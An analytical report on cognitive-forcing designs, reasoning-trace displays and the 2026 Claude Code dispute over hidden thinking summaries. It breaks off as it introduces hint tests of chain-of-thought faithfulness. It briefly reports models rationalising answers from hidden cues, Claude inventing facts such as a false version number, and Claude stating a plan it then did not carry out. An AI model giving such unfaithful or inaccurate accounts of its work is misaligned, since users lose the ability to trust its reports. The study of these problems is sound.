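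### Answer first, wait, or ask

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors may have to complete a checklist or take a "diagnostic time-out" before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photos of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and swap it for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten, so guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both choices right about 1%.

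A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate ingredient. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a careful reader could notice that rice, for example, was missing.

In the two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared straight away. One of them also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs added a step:

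- **Answer first:** participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask:** the advice stayed hidden until participants clicked a button.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
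| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole swap right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got the whole swap right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing designs cut overreliance on the first choice from 64% to 48%, a fairly small effect (Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations, was 0.36). For the whole swap, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance. People with no AI still did much better on these meals than people with a forcing design, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from wrong advice.

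Forcing also made no detectable difference to accuracy across all the meals. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they probably did a little worse when it was right. Based on the rounded averages, they found the right ingredient in roughly 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for people using the ordinary designs. That gap may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that people who had become more sceptical of the AI also rejected some of its good advice.

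The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so designers can't use the experiment to choose among them. The designs would also feel quite different in a real product than they did in the experiment. A chatbot that reasons for half a minute already makes users wait, but they may spend that time in another window. The participants, by contrast, had the photo in front of them and a question to answer.

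### Who disliked the forcing designs, and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues say that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the group averages support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64), but they didn't find the task any harder. With the forcing designs, they trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less inclined to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant.

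Most of the evidence for the trade-off is correlational. People who trusted or liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. This could mean that the effective designs were unpleasant to use, but it could also mean that trusting people follow bad advice under any design.

The researchers then split participants at the median score for need for cognition.

| | High need for cognition: ordinary → forcing | Low need for cognition: ordinary → forcing |
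|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Would use it often (1 to 5) | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient. The larger benefit for high scorers appears mostly in the whole swap, where their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Low scorers' accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't significant. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't establish that the effects differ.

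People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, rated the forcing designs lower for trust and liking than the ordinary ones, but people with a low need for cognition did not. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second group might therefore accept stricter forcing than the study used.

### Did people read the explanation or just think harder?

People who answer first may catch an AI's error from their own knowledge, so a fall in overreliance doesn't show that they read the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested engagement more directly by measuring whether people learned anything from what the AI told them. They reasoned that people who process an explanation carefully should remember some of it.

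Participants saw pairs of meals and picked the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrates. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. Every fact came up three times, in different meals:

1. The first question tested what the participant already knew.
2. The second came with one of several kinds of help.
3. The third tested whether they had learned the fact.

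The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person made:

learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has made half of the possible improvement, which counts as 0.5. If the score falls, the researchers divide the drop by the earlier score, so going from 50% to 25% counts as −0.5.

Three experiments each used a different kind of AI help. Each also included some questions on which participants got no AI help and learned only after answering whether they were right. On other questions, they got that feedback plus the explanation.

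| AI help | Learning with the AI | Learning with feedback only | Learning with feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Answer first, then both (268 people) | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers to the question at hand. But people who got a recommendation learned no more than people who were just told whether they were right, even if they had answered before seeing it. People learned only when the AI gave an explanation and left them to work out the answer. The same pattern appeared when Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants (the paper gives their number as both 270 and 300).

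Gajos and Mamykina suggest that having people answer first, a form of cognitive forcing, may reduce overreliance because people reflect on their own knowledge and stick to their own judgement rather than combining it with what the AI tells them. If so, designers could use this step to get people to think for themselves, but it may do little to get them to read explanations.

The lack of learning has other possible explanations. People may pay more attention to feedback on their answer than to advice from a "Meal Assistant". The screens also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the first two.

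### Giving the explanation without the answer

Gajos and Mamykina describe a similar study of satellite navigation, in which some people saw their position on a map and others also got arrows telling them where to turn. The two groups found their way equally well, but the people without arrows learned more about the route.

Withholding the recommendation also doesn't seem to have hurt people's performance much in the nutrition task. People who got only the explanation made 0.422 of the possible improvement on the question they were answering, compared with 0.341 for people in the first experiment who also got a recommendation. These figures come from different samples, one mostly paid workers and the other mostly unpaid volunteers, so they don't show that the explanation alone works better.

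The task suited this design unusually well. Someone who has to pick the fattier meal and reads that avocados are a significant source of fat only needs to look for the avocado. The explanation is short, relevant and easy to apply, much like the verifiable explanations that Fok and Weld recommend. By contrast, a heat map on a skin photograph wouldn't let most people work out the diagnosis, and few people who ask a chatbot for a translation want the grammar explained.

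The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiments can't show whether people given only an explanation would notice a false one. People may be less likely to doubt a conclusion they have reached themselves. Gajos and Mamykina leave the effect on overreliance to future work. They also found that people high in need for cognition learned more from the explanation alone than others (0.388 vs. 0.255, p = 0.02), but the two groups learned similar amounts from explanations given as feedback.

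A less drastic option is a partial explanation, which leaves out some of the AI's rationale so users must work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this idea in two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants. In a review of earlier work, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) say that explanation designs of this sort have reduced overreliance. They warn that adding any more explanation to an already long AI output may overload the reader.

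### Asking users to reflect

A designer can also keep both the recommendation and the explanation, and add a question for the user. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six additions to an AI that helped people choose meals for managing diabetes. The 108 participants each answered 20 questions, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion and one of the six additions. Only 18 participants saw each addition.

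The first two stages also test answering first, since everyone committed to a choice before seeing the AI's. Doing so did little to protect them from the AI's mistakes. People who had been right on their own abandoned the right answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%) when the AI was wrong, while people who had been wrong switched to a right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%) when the AI was right.

| Addition in the third stage | Change in accuracy |
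|---|---|
| The AI's confidence in its suggestion | Significant gain (p = 0.004) |
| Chart of the AI's and the user's past performance | No significant gain (p = 0.092) |
| Questions from the AI that prompt reflection | No significant gain (p = 0.302) |
| User enters their own confidence and guesses the AI's | No significant gain (p = 0.674) |

The other two additions were a written and a visual explanation. Only one of them raised accuracy, and Chen and colleagues contradict themselves about which.

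In this study, adding a simple number had a detectable benefit, but the two additions that asked people to reflect did not. This is weak evidence that reflection fails, because a study with 18 people per group could easily have missed a useful effect. The tests also compared each group with its own earlier answers, rather than comparing the additions with each other.

The AI's questions could affect people in ways the designer didn't intend. Some participants noticed that the questions mentioned pizza when there was none on the plate, which made one of them want to pick the other meal. The questions had exposed a mistake, but misidentifying a food doesn't necessarily make the AI's recommendation wrong.

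### Questioning a plan before accepting a draft

Choosing between meals is much simpler than reviewing a long piece of writing. Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on AI writing tools that first produce a plan and then write a draft from it. They gave 214 people five tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. In three of the tasks, they planted a fault in the plan, which carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps.

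Participants read the plan and draft and rated whether they were ready to use. Before giving a final rating and written feedback, they met one of four conditions:

- **Assumptions:** they picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed.
- **What if:** they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
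- **Control:** they just clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions question produced the lowest rate of missed faults, and the what-if question produced the highest. The difference between the two was significant but small (p = 0.008, and 0.19 on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). After correction for multiple comparisons, no version differed significantly from the control, a "Proceed" button. The experiment therefore suggests that the assumptions question is better than the what-if question, but it is uncertain whether either is better than the control. The abstract nevertheless presents the assumptions question as the most effective at reducing overreliance.

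Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. They report that the assumptions question lowered the odds of accurate feedback to 0.45 times those in the control group (p = 0.002). This contradicts their raw figures, in which the group given that question was the most accurate. The model ranks all four groups in exactly the reverse of their raw order, and it also shows people doing better on the faulty plans, when they actually did worse. One plausible explanation is that the results were mislabelled and the model predicts inaccurate feedback. In that case the result would support the assumptions question, but as published it can't be used as evidence for or against it.

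There is better evidence that the questions changed what people looked at. The researchers interviewed 12 other people while they worked. Before any question appeared, five concentrated on the draft first and only four started with the plan. The questions then led people to inspect steps they had skipped, and often to return to the source material. In the main experiment, people who got the assumptions question examined more than one step on average, although the software required only one.

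People's impressions didn't match the results here either. They rated the combined version as more helpful than either question alone, although it did not detectably reduce errors. Some interviewees thought the what-if question was the best at making them think, even though it did worst on overreliance.

### Making the reasoning easier to inspect

The second strategy tries to make answers easier to check, while leaving users free to accept them whenever they like. On the cost-benefit account, this should lead more people to check.

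*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that turns a reasoning trace into a diagram. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides each trace from DeepSeek-R1 into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it, and settling on an answer. The user sees a one-sentence summary of each phase and can click through to more detailed summaries and then to the original text. One version arranges the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other as a timeline on which longer phases take up more space.

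Eighteen people each examined three traces, one as plain text and one in each version of the diagram.

| Median result | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of their summary of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ease of the task (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Correctly judged the model's answer, out of 18 | 17 | 17 | 16 |

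The diagrams made traces easier to understand and less tiring to work with, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred them to plain text. One compared the plain trace to a book without chapters. But the diagrams didn't save a significant amount of time, perhaps because people spent time exploring and clicking.

They also made no difference to how well people judged the model's answer. The experiment had little chance of showing a difference, because the three problems were easy and nearly everyone judged all the answers correctly. One problem asked how many hair clips someone sold in two months. A fair test would need problems that readers can't solve at a glance and traces that contain errors.

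The diagrams did show how much of a trace may be unnecessary. In two of the three traces, checking took up 65% and 88% of the steps. One participant noticed that the model had already solved each problem by the end of the second phase. Someone who knew this could read the first solution and skip most of the rest. A user might also misread long checking as a sign of care or repeated hesitation as error, and participants reacted in both ways.

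The second model's summaries can introduce further mistakes, because a user who reads only the top level relies on Gemini to describe DeepSeek's text accurately. Felder and colleagues also do not claim that the trace itself matches DeepSeek's internal process.

### Letting users edit the reasoning

*Interactive Reasoning* goes further with a prototype, Hippo, that lets people change the reasoning before the model answers. Hippo displays the reasoning as a tree of topics. Someone who asks where to go for spring break might see branches for beaches, cities and budget. They can delete a branch, correct a mistaken assumption or add a consideration, and the model then writes its answer from the edited tree. When the user points to a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights the related parts of the reasoning.

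This gives people a reason to read other than catching errors. Only the user knows that they hate crowded beaches, so they can get a better answer by reading the branch. Hippo also combines the two strategies by sometimes pausing to ask the user for missing information.

An early version paused at every step for confirmation, which took too much of people's attention. The designers changed it to pause only when the model needed context or clarification, and let users skip the question. They had also seen early users quickly lose patience when they had to deal with every part of a long trace.

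In a study with 16 participants, people reported more control, a better grasp of the reasoning, more awareness of its assumptions and more confidence in their final decision with Hippo than with a simpler editable display. These are self-reports about decisions with no agreed right answer, and in the LSAT experiment people's confidence was almost unrelated to their scores. Hippo may well give people answers that suit them better, but there is no evidence yet on whether it helps them spot bad reasoning.

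### Comparing the designs

| Design | What the user must do | Effect on errors | Cost in time and liking | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, wait or ask for advice | Choose, wait 30 seconds or click | Less overreliance on one of two choices, no overall gain in accuracy | Seems more complex; trust fell among people high in need for cognition | Fair: 199 people, one low-stakes task |
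| Explanation without a recommendation | Work out the answer | Better answers and more learning than without AI; effect on AI errors unknown | Not compared with ordinary advice | Fairly good for learning: two samples of over 200 |
| Reflective questions, or entering own confidence | Respond to a question or estimate confidence | No detectable gain | Rated as less useful than a written explanation | Weak: 18 people per version |
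| Questioning a plan's assumptions | Examine at least one step | Better than a what-if question, not clearly better than nothing | No detectable rise in workload | Fair size, but conflicting analyses |
| Diagram of the trace | Open the parts of interest | No difference on easy problems | Less workload, no clear time saving, strongly preferred | Weak on errors: 18 people |
| Editable reasoning tree | Read, edit and answer occasional questions | Not measured against right answers | More sense of control | Weak on errors: 16 people |

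The designs people liked most have the least evidence of reducing errors. This may be partly because researchers measured different things. Those who studied forcing designs planted wrong answers and counted how often people accepted them, while those who studied diagrams mostly asked whether people understood the text. These experiments don't show whether a diagram of a faulty trace would help people catch more errors than a 30-second delay would.

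Giving an explanation without a recommendation is currently the most promising design where people need to learn, such as in training or education. For routine decisions, the case for any of the designs is weaker. Showing the AI's confidence is easy and worked well in the diabetes study, but the confidence figure has to be reliable.

### Interrupting people only when it matters

If forcing helps when the AI is wrong and hurts slightly when it is right, designers could use it only on doubtful answers. Buçinca and colleagues propose this to keep most of the benefit while annoying people less. The system would need to predict, for each decision, whether an interruption was likely to help, and they suggest basing that prediction on the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition.

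Their figures give an idea of how much this could help. Suppose an AI gives 100 suggestions, 25 of them wrong, and people find the right ingredient at the rates in the meal experiment. Suppose also that the system flags the 40 suggestions with the lowest confidence, and that these include 20 of the 25 errors.

| When the user has to wait 30 seconds | Right choices out of 100 | Total waiting time |
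|---|---|---|
| Never | 56 | None |
| For every answer | 57 | 50 minutes |
| For the 40 flagged answers | 59 | 20 minutes |

Targeted forcing does better than constant forcing because it doesn't interrupt people on most of the answers the AI got right. The gain is modest, and the example assumes that forcing changes people's behaviour by the same amount whether it is rare or constant. It could work better when rare, because people would notice it. But they might also learn to assume that an answer is safe when nothing interrupts them, and then check even less. They would then be most likely to miss the five errors that the AI made with confidence.

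The simplest adaptive features have made little difference so far. In one of the two ordinary designs in the meal experiment, a confidence figure appeared only when the AI was unsure, and people did no better than with the explanation alone. Bansal and colleagues similarly found no significant benefit from their adaptive explanations. The selective policies that Khanna and colleagues favour have not yet been tested.

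The tutoring software results give a little more support to adapting to the person. Showing the first page automatically got students low in need for cognition to engage, at least for a while. A chatbot would have to identify these users with a questionnaire, which few would fill in, or guess from click logs, which don't show why someone skipped an explanation.

### Would people stop using a tool that slows them down?

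The main practical objection to cognitive forcing is that users will resist it or move to a faster product. Buçinca and colleagues accept that systems that use it may have fewer users. A 30-second wait for each of the 13 meals in one half of the experiment came to six and a half minutes, in a study that took 15 minutes on average. With the same wait, a chatbot user who asks 20 questions a day would spend ten minutes a day waiting, mostly on answers that were right.

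One reply is that people are poor judges of what helps them. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students learned more from demanding, active classes but preferred passive ones and thought the passive ones taught them more. This may justify a teacher in choosing the harder method, but it doesn't answer the objection, because chatbot users, unlike students, can switch to an alternative in a minute. The argument works better for hospitals and banks, which choose the software their staff use, though a doctor with a full waiting room may still click through a forced step without thinking.

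Another reply is that the added step needn't be unpleasant. In the writing experiment, people who had to answer questions reported similar workloads to those who didn't. Ghosh and colleagues asked their 12 interviewees what they would want in everyday tools, and ten chose at least one of the two questions. One who objected said that the extra step interrupted their thinking. It is easier to favour a feature in an interview than to put up with it every day, so these answers probably overstate how many people would leave it switched on.

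The number of people who finished that experiment in each group gives a rough hint about how many gave up. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started at about the same size. Sixty people finished in the control group, 45 with the assumptions question, 50 with the what-if question and 59 with both. The assumptions group therefore seems to have lost the most people, whereas the group with both questions should have lost the most if extra work drove people away. The people who stayed in the assumptions group may have been more diligent, which makes its low rate of missed faults a little less convincing.

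None of these experiments gave people a realistic chance to leave. Most participants were paid to finish, and no faster version was available. A better test would give people a tool for several weeks with the forcing step switched on, let them switch that step off, and record how many did so and how many errors they then accepted. Until someone runs such a test, it seems wise to save forcing steps for decisions where a mistake would be serious, since users are most likely to tolerate a delay there.

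## What happens in products and workplaces, and what users say

Most of the experiments showed people an explanation during a single session. In a product, the company decides whether an explanation appears, and users may live with that decision for months. In one well-documented case, Anthropic hid the reasoning of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, by default in early 2026. It explained why on a public forum, where users argued back.

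A programmer using Claude Code types a request into a terminal, which is a window for text commands. The model reads files, edits code and runs commands on its own, sometimes for hours. A mistake early in a long task can waste a lot of time and money, so these users have more reason than most to follow what the AI is doing.

### "Most people don't look at it"

Claude Code began hiding summaries of the model's thinking by default with version 2.1.69 in early March 2026, according to Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic*. About a month later Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, defended the change on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny, writing that Anthropic hides the thinking "since most people don't look at it". Hiding it also means Anthropic doesn't have to produce summaries, so the tool responds faster. Cherny said the change doesn't affect how much the model thinks, and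 anyone who wants the summaries back can turn on the showThinkingSummaries setting.

His post gave no figures, and "most people don't look at it" could describe different habits. Suppose ten programmers each give the tool 20 tasks. If each programmer opens the thinking only for the one task that goes wrong, everyone looks at it, but on only 5% of tasks. If one programmer reads it every time and the other nine never do, 90% of people don't look, but someone reads it on 10% of tasks.

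It also matters how easy the thinking was to see when Anthropic formed this view. In a February thread, bcherny described a layout in which users had to press Ctrl+O to see the thinking. If his later statement refers to that layout, some of the people who didn't look may not have known how. In the tutoring experiment, three of the nine students who never opened the explanation hadn't noticed the button. How often people open a hidden explanation is therefore weak evidence of how many would read a visible one.

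Summaries of a model's thinking can be worthwhile even for someone who rarely reads them. Suppose they add two seconds to each response, and a programmer gets 200 responses a day. That adds up to just under seven minutes of waiting. If reading one summary a day saves half an hour of puzzling over a failed task, the programmer still comes out ahead. A colleague who never reads them only loses time, so an optional setting can suit them both, provided they know it exists.

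### Hidden thinking or less thinking?

Cherny was replying to a complaint from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD. She argued that the tool had got worse since about February and linked the decline to its thinking being hidden, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*. Her evidence came from 6,852 sessions containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

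The difficulty is that Anthropic made several changes at around the same time, and only some of them affected the model's work.

| Change in early 2026 | Effect on the model's work | How users can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter activity log (dispute in February) | None | Verbose mode |
| Model decides how long to think (9 February) | Can think less on some requests | A technical setting |
| Medium effort by default (3 March) | Less thinking | The /effort command |
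| Thinking text hidden by default (early March) | None, according to Cherny | showThinkingSummaries |

According to the complaint, thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February, before the text disappeared by default. Someone who saw less reasoning could still easily blame its absence for worse code. Cherny attributed the fall in thinking to the second and third changes in the table, but by his own dates the lower effort setting arrived on 3 March, too late to explain it.

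Anthropic's engineering team later blamed some of the problems on a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier thinking during a session. Without a record of why it had made its choices, Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The team said the display change was unrelated to the bug, but the change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, which helps explain why Anthropic's own tests missed it.

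The analysis behind the complaint has weaknesses too. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, gives the same counts of sessions and reasoning blocks, so it appears to be the same analysis. According to the text, Claude produced it from one user's logs, and the January logs, which held much of the work from before the decline, had been deleted. Cherny added that Claude may misread logs without thinking text as evidence that no thinking took place.

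According to Clubic, Laurenzo asked Anthropic to say whether it was capping the model's thinking, to show how many tokens (the small units of text that models process) the model used for thinking on each request, and to offer engineering teams a subscription with more thinking. None of these changes would require anyone to read the reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, users had lost a rough ability to check how much work the model was doing, and a token count would have restored much of that ability.

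Such a number might help people spot errors. In another Hacker News reply, Cherny looked into a user's report of made-up facts, including a false version number, and found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented them, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. This diagnosis was provisional and covered only one user's sessions, so it can't establish a general rule. But users could read a label like "answered without thinking" in about a second, and they would know which answers to check first.

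### The activity log

The earlier dispute was about how Claude Code logs its actions. Version 2.1.20 stopped listing the names of the files it read and instead printed lines like "Read 3 files". A French trade-press report, *« Suppression idiote d'informations précieuses »* ("idiotic removal of valuable information"), explains why programmers objected. They used the names to notice when Claude was working from the wrong files, to protect sensitive ones, and to review what it had done. Stopping a mistaken search early also saved them money, since they may pay for every token.

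Cherny said the old log no longer suited the tool. When Claude Code launched, it could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. A year later it often ran for minutes or hours, and users complained that the output was overwhelming. Anthropic's staff tried the shorter log for over a month before release. Cherny said most users preferred it, though he accepted that it had failed some of them.

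Again he gave no figures. Staff are also unusual test users, because they probably know the tool's shortcuts and behavior better than customers do. Cherny similarly wrote in the same post that the team could no longer design for itself now that so many engineers relied on the tool.

A chief technology officer who replied wanted to see the file names for only the first three seconds of a task. In a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" may belong to several unrelated parts of the business, and the model can easily start in the wrong one. Once he knew it was looking in the right place, he moved on to other work. Another user asked what anyone was supposed to do with the information that Claude had read two files.

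File names suit this purpose because someone who knows the code can tell at a glance that a file is irrelevant, much as people in the maze experiment could see a route going through a wall. The log records what the tool did, so users don't have to wonder whether the log matches the model's real reasons. Thinking text tells them more about the model's plans but takes longer to read and is harder to verify. A programmer who watches the log but never opens the thinking text is still using an explanation.

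Anthropic responded by changing verbose mode, an existing setting, to show the file names and leave the remaining detail behind Ctrl+O. Some users had already rejected verbose mode because it showed far too much, and didn't realise it had changed. Cherny conceded that the team should probably have renamed it.

### Why people read the reasoning

Programmers on Hacker News and on the forum of Cursor, a rival coding tool, described several uses for the text.

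| Purpose | When they read | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a wrong approach | While the model works | Its current plan and files |
| Protect files | Before it makes a change | What it is about to do |
| Work out why a task failed | Afterwards | The assumption that went wrong |
| Improve the request | During or after the task | What the model had to guess |
| Keep a record | Perhaps months later | A complete and accurate account |

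In the Cursor thread *Thinking cycles cannot be expanded?*, one user worried that a model might wipe out work they had not yet saved to the project's history. That user also used the reasoning to write standing rules for the model, so it wouldn't repeat a mistake. Another often interrupted the AI after spotting an error partway through its reasoning.

One user who replied to Cherny's April post on Hacker News said they often realised, while reading the reasoning, that their own request had left something out. Hippo, the editable reasoning tree, was designed for a similar use.

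In the February thread, a user described seeing the model write that it needed to look at three things to understand a problem, and then not look at them. A reader can compare the plan with the log and see that the work wasn't done, even if the plan isn't a faithful account of the model's internal process.

How much of the trace users need depends on their purpose. A short list of assumptions could help someone improve a request, and file names may be enough to reveal a wrong start, but an audit requires more. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) describes opening Claude Code's saved logs to inspect its reasoning and finding an encrypted string of about 600 characters with no readable text. Users can't decrypt it, and the screen shows only a summary. He warns people to know this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

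Some users have programs read an AI's reasoning for them. One Hacker News user set up programs to watch the reasoning of his unsupervised agents. Whenever the word "pragmatic" appeared, a program interrupted the model and instructed it to find the correct fix instead. The programs also reacted when Claude described a problem as "pre-existing", which he said was never true. A company that counts how often people open a reasoning panel would miss this kind of use.

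Some people may also want to follow the AI's work even when they don't expect to correct it. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on workshops in London, where some developers said they felt pushed out of the programming process and pointed to the missing reasoning text. This is a second-hand account of what a few attendees said.

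### The case for not reading

Several users in the same threads doubted that the text was worth reading. One argued that programmers should review the code instead, because it will always be a better record of what the AI did than its thinking. This is a reasonable policy when the change is short and the tests are good. It works less well when the model has spent an hour on the wrong problem, because by then the user has already lost that time.

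Others had found the reasoning misleading. One user had often watched Claude write confused, irrelevant thoughts and then take the right action. Interrupting at that point would have stopped work that was going well. The rate of such false alarms is f in the earlier formula for when reading is worthwhile. The user with the automatic interruptions seems to have assumed that f was close to zero, but another programmer replied that Claude had correctly identified pre-existing problems in his projects.

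Nobody in these threads counted how many interruptions helped and how many did harm. People are likely to remember stopping a disaster but may never find out that a task they interrupted would have succeeded, so their accounts probably overstate the benefit of watching.

The text can also be too long or too thin to be useful. *What Is Reasoning*, an August 2026 blog post, says that the traces of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can be long and confusing, and that this is a good reason to keep them separate from the answer. The Cursor users had the opposite problem. One expanded a nine-second thought and found little more than the words "Adding early return". A user who finds a few panels like that has good reason to stop opening them in that product, but might well read a better explanation.

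### When the user isn't the one who turned it off

A user who sees no explanation may not have chosen that. For Claude, whether explanations are shown by default depends on the product and the model.

| Where someone uses Claude | What appears by default |
|---|---|
| Claude app | A closed section that opens to a summary |
| Claude Code in a terminal | A collapsed stub |
| Software built on Claude Opus 4.6 or earlier models with thinking on | A summary, if the developer displays it |
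| Software built on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 | No thinking text, unless the developer requests it |

Anthropic's settings page for Claude Code advises people who want to spend less to reduce the thinking itself. In other companies' software, the developer decides whether users can see a summary of the thinking. Anthropic's current documentation shows that newer models return an empty summary field by default, so unless the developer changes that setting, customers have no panel to open or ignore.

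Anthropic had reduced in stages what users could see. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, its Claude 4 models returned a summary of the thinking rather than the full text. The later change in default removed the summary too, unless someone asked for it.

DeepSeek shows the full reasoning trace, while OpenAI and Google offer summaries for their main models, so hiding the trace isn't technically necessary.

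Anthropic and its users have suggested several reasons for hiding the text, and each one supports a different amount of hiding.

The answer starts to appear sooner if the server doesn't send any thinking text. Anthropic's documentation gives this as the main benefit of leaving the text out. The same page says that summaries add only minimal delay, so the time saved on each response may be small, but it could add up in a tool that responds hundreds of times a day.

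Long sessions produce more text than most people can follow, and a terminal has little room for it. That clutter is a good reason to close the panel, but the screen would stay tidy even if users could open the closed panel to read a summary.

Hiding the thinking text doesn't lower the user's bill. A user in the Hacker News thread *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output* objected to paying for tokens that customers can't read. Anthropic may save money by not running the second model that writes the summaries, though Cherny mentioned only the shorter delay.

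**Misuse and copying.** The documentation says that showing summaries instead of the full thinking prevents misuse, but it doesn't specify what kind. Many Hacker News users assume that Anthropic wants to stop rivals from training their own models on Claude's reasoning, a practice known as distillation. That guess is plausible. Some newer Claude models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

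Fear of copying could explain why no setting returns the raw trace. It does not explain well why the company hides the summaries by default, since a rival could turn them on as easily as any other customer. A wish to avoid delay and clutter explains that decision better. A user in the June thread suggested that the company might also not want to answer for unvetted passing thoughts, which is close to OpenAI's worry about harmful content in raw traces.

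### How far to trust complaints, companies and stated wishes

People who never read the reasoning had no reason to complain when it disappeared. The threads therefore overrepresent readers, and the number of complaints is little help in estimating how many people read the reasoning. A company whose tool has 100,000 users would get 100 complaints if 5,000 of them read the reasoning and 2% of those readers complained, or if 50,000 read it and 0.2% complained.

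Complaints are better evidence about why people read. A programmer who describes catching a wrong assumption shows that the text can help with this, even if few others use it that way. The details of such accounts are less reliable. In the April thread, one user first wrote that he stops Claude when its thinking goes in the wrong direction. When challenged, he said he usually reads the reasoning only after something has gone wrong, to decide how to try again. Both statements may be true, but a designer who relied on the first would build a live display, when the user mostly needs a record he can search later.

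A company's statements about its users are valuable because it can see what the majority who never comment do. But it also has an interest in defending a decision it has already made, and it can choose which numbers to publish. Cherny confirmed one user's effort setting from data that Claude Code sends back, so Anthropic has at least some information about how people configure the tool. If it also records who has turned summaries on, the number of those users would be more informative than a general statement that most people don't look.

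Even that figure would understate the demand, because people often don't notice settings. Anthropic announced the lower effort level in a dialog box and displayed the level the first few times people opened the tool. One user still didn't know about it until the quality of the work collapsed, and says fixing the problem took perhaps a day. Someone who missed that announcement could also have missed the setting that restores the summaries.

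Asking people whether they want explanations can overstate demand, because saying yes to more information takes no effort. Someone asked whether an AI should explain itself will probably think of an important decision or a memorable failure rather than the 200th routine response of the day. When Chan's participants had an actual choice, only about 45% asked for the explanations, while about 80% asked for the risk scores. People may also like explanations that don't help them. Nearly everyone in the ReTrace study preferred diagrams to plain text, but they were no better at judging the model's answers with the diagrams.

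Programmers are also unusual users. They can interrupt the model, undo its changes and try again, and they often learn from a failed test that something went wrong, which gives them a reason to go back and read the explanation. Someone who asks Claude about a rental contract gets an answer within seconds or minutes, and may not learn it was wrong until the landlord's lawyer writes back. They have little chance to steer the model and no visible failure to diagnose, so most of the programmers' reasons for reading don't apply to them.

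Professionals in other fields may want something different. A programmer can test an AI's work by running it, but a doctor can't undo a treatment and start over. This may be partly why the clinicians mentioned earlier asked for proof of validation instead of explanations.

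## Tests of whether a model's stated reasoning matches what drove its answer

A programmer who stops Claude Code because of something in its thinking text assumes that the text reflects what the model is doing. Reading the text closely can't confirm this, so researchers change the question or the thinking text and see how this affects the answer.

### Planting a hint

The best-known method is the hint test. It goes back to Turpin and co-authors, who found in 2023 that language models can use a chain of thought to rationalise an answer that came from a superficial cue in the prompt, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. A typical test works like this:

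1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers B.
2. They ask again, but add a hint that points to D, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
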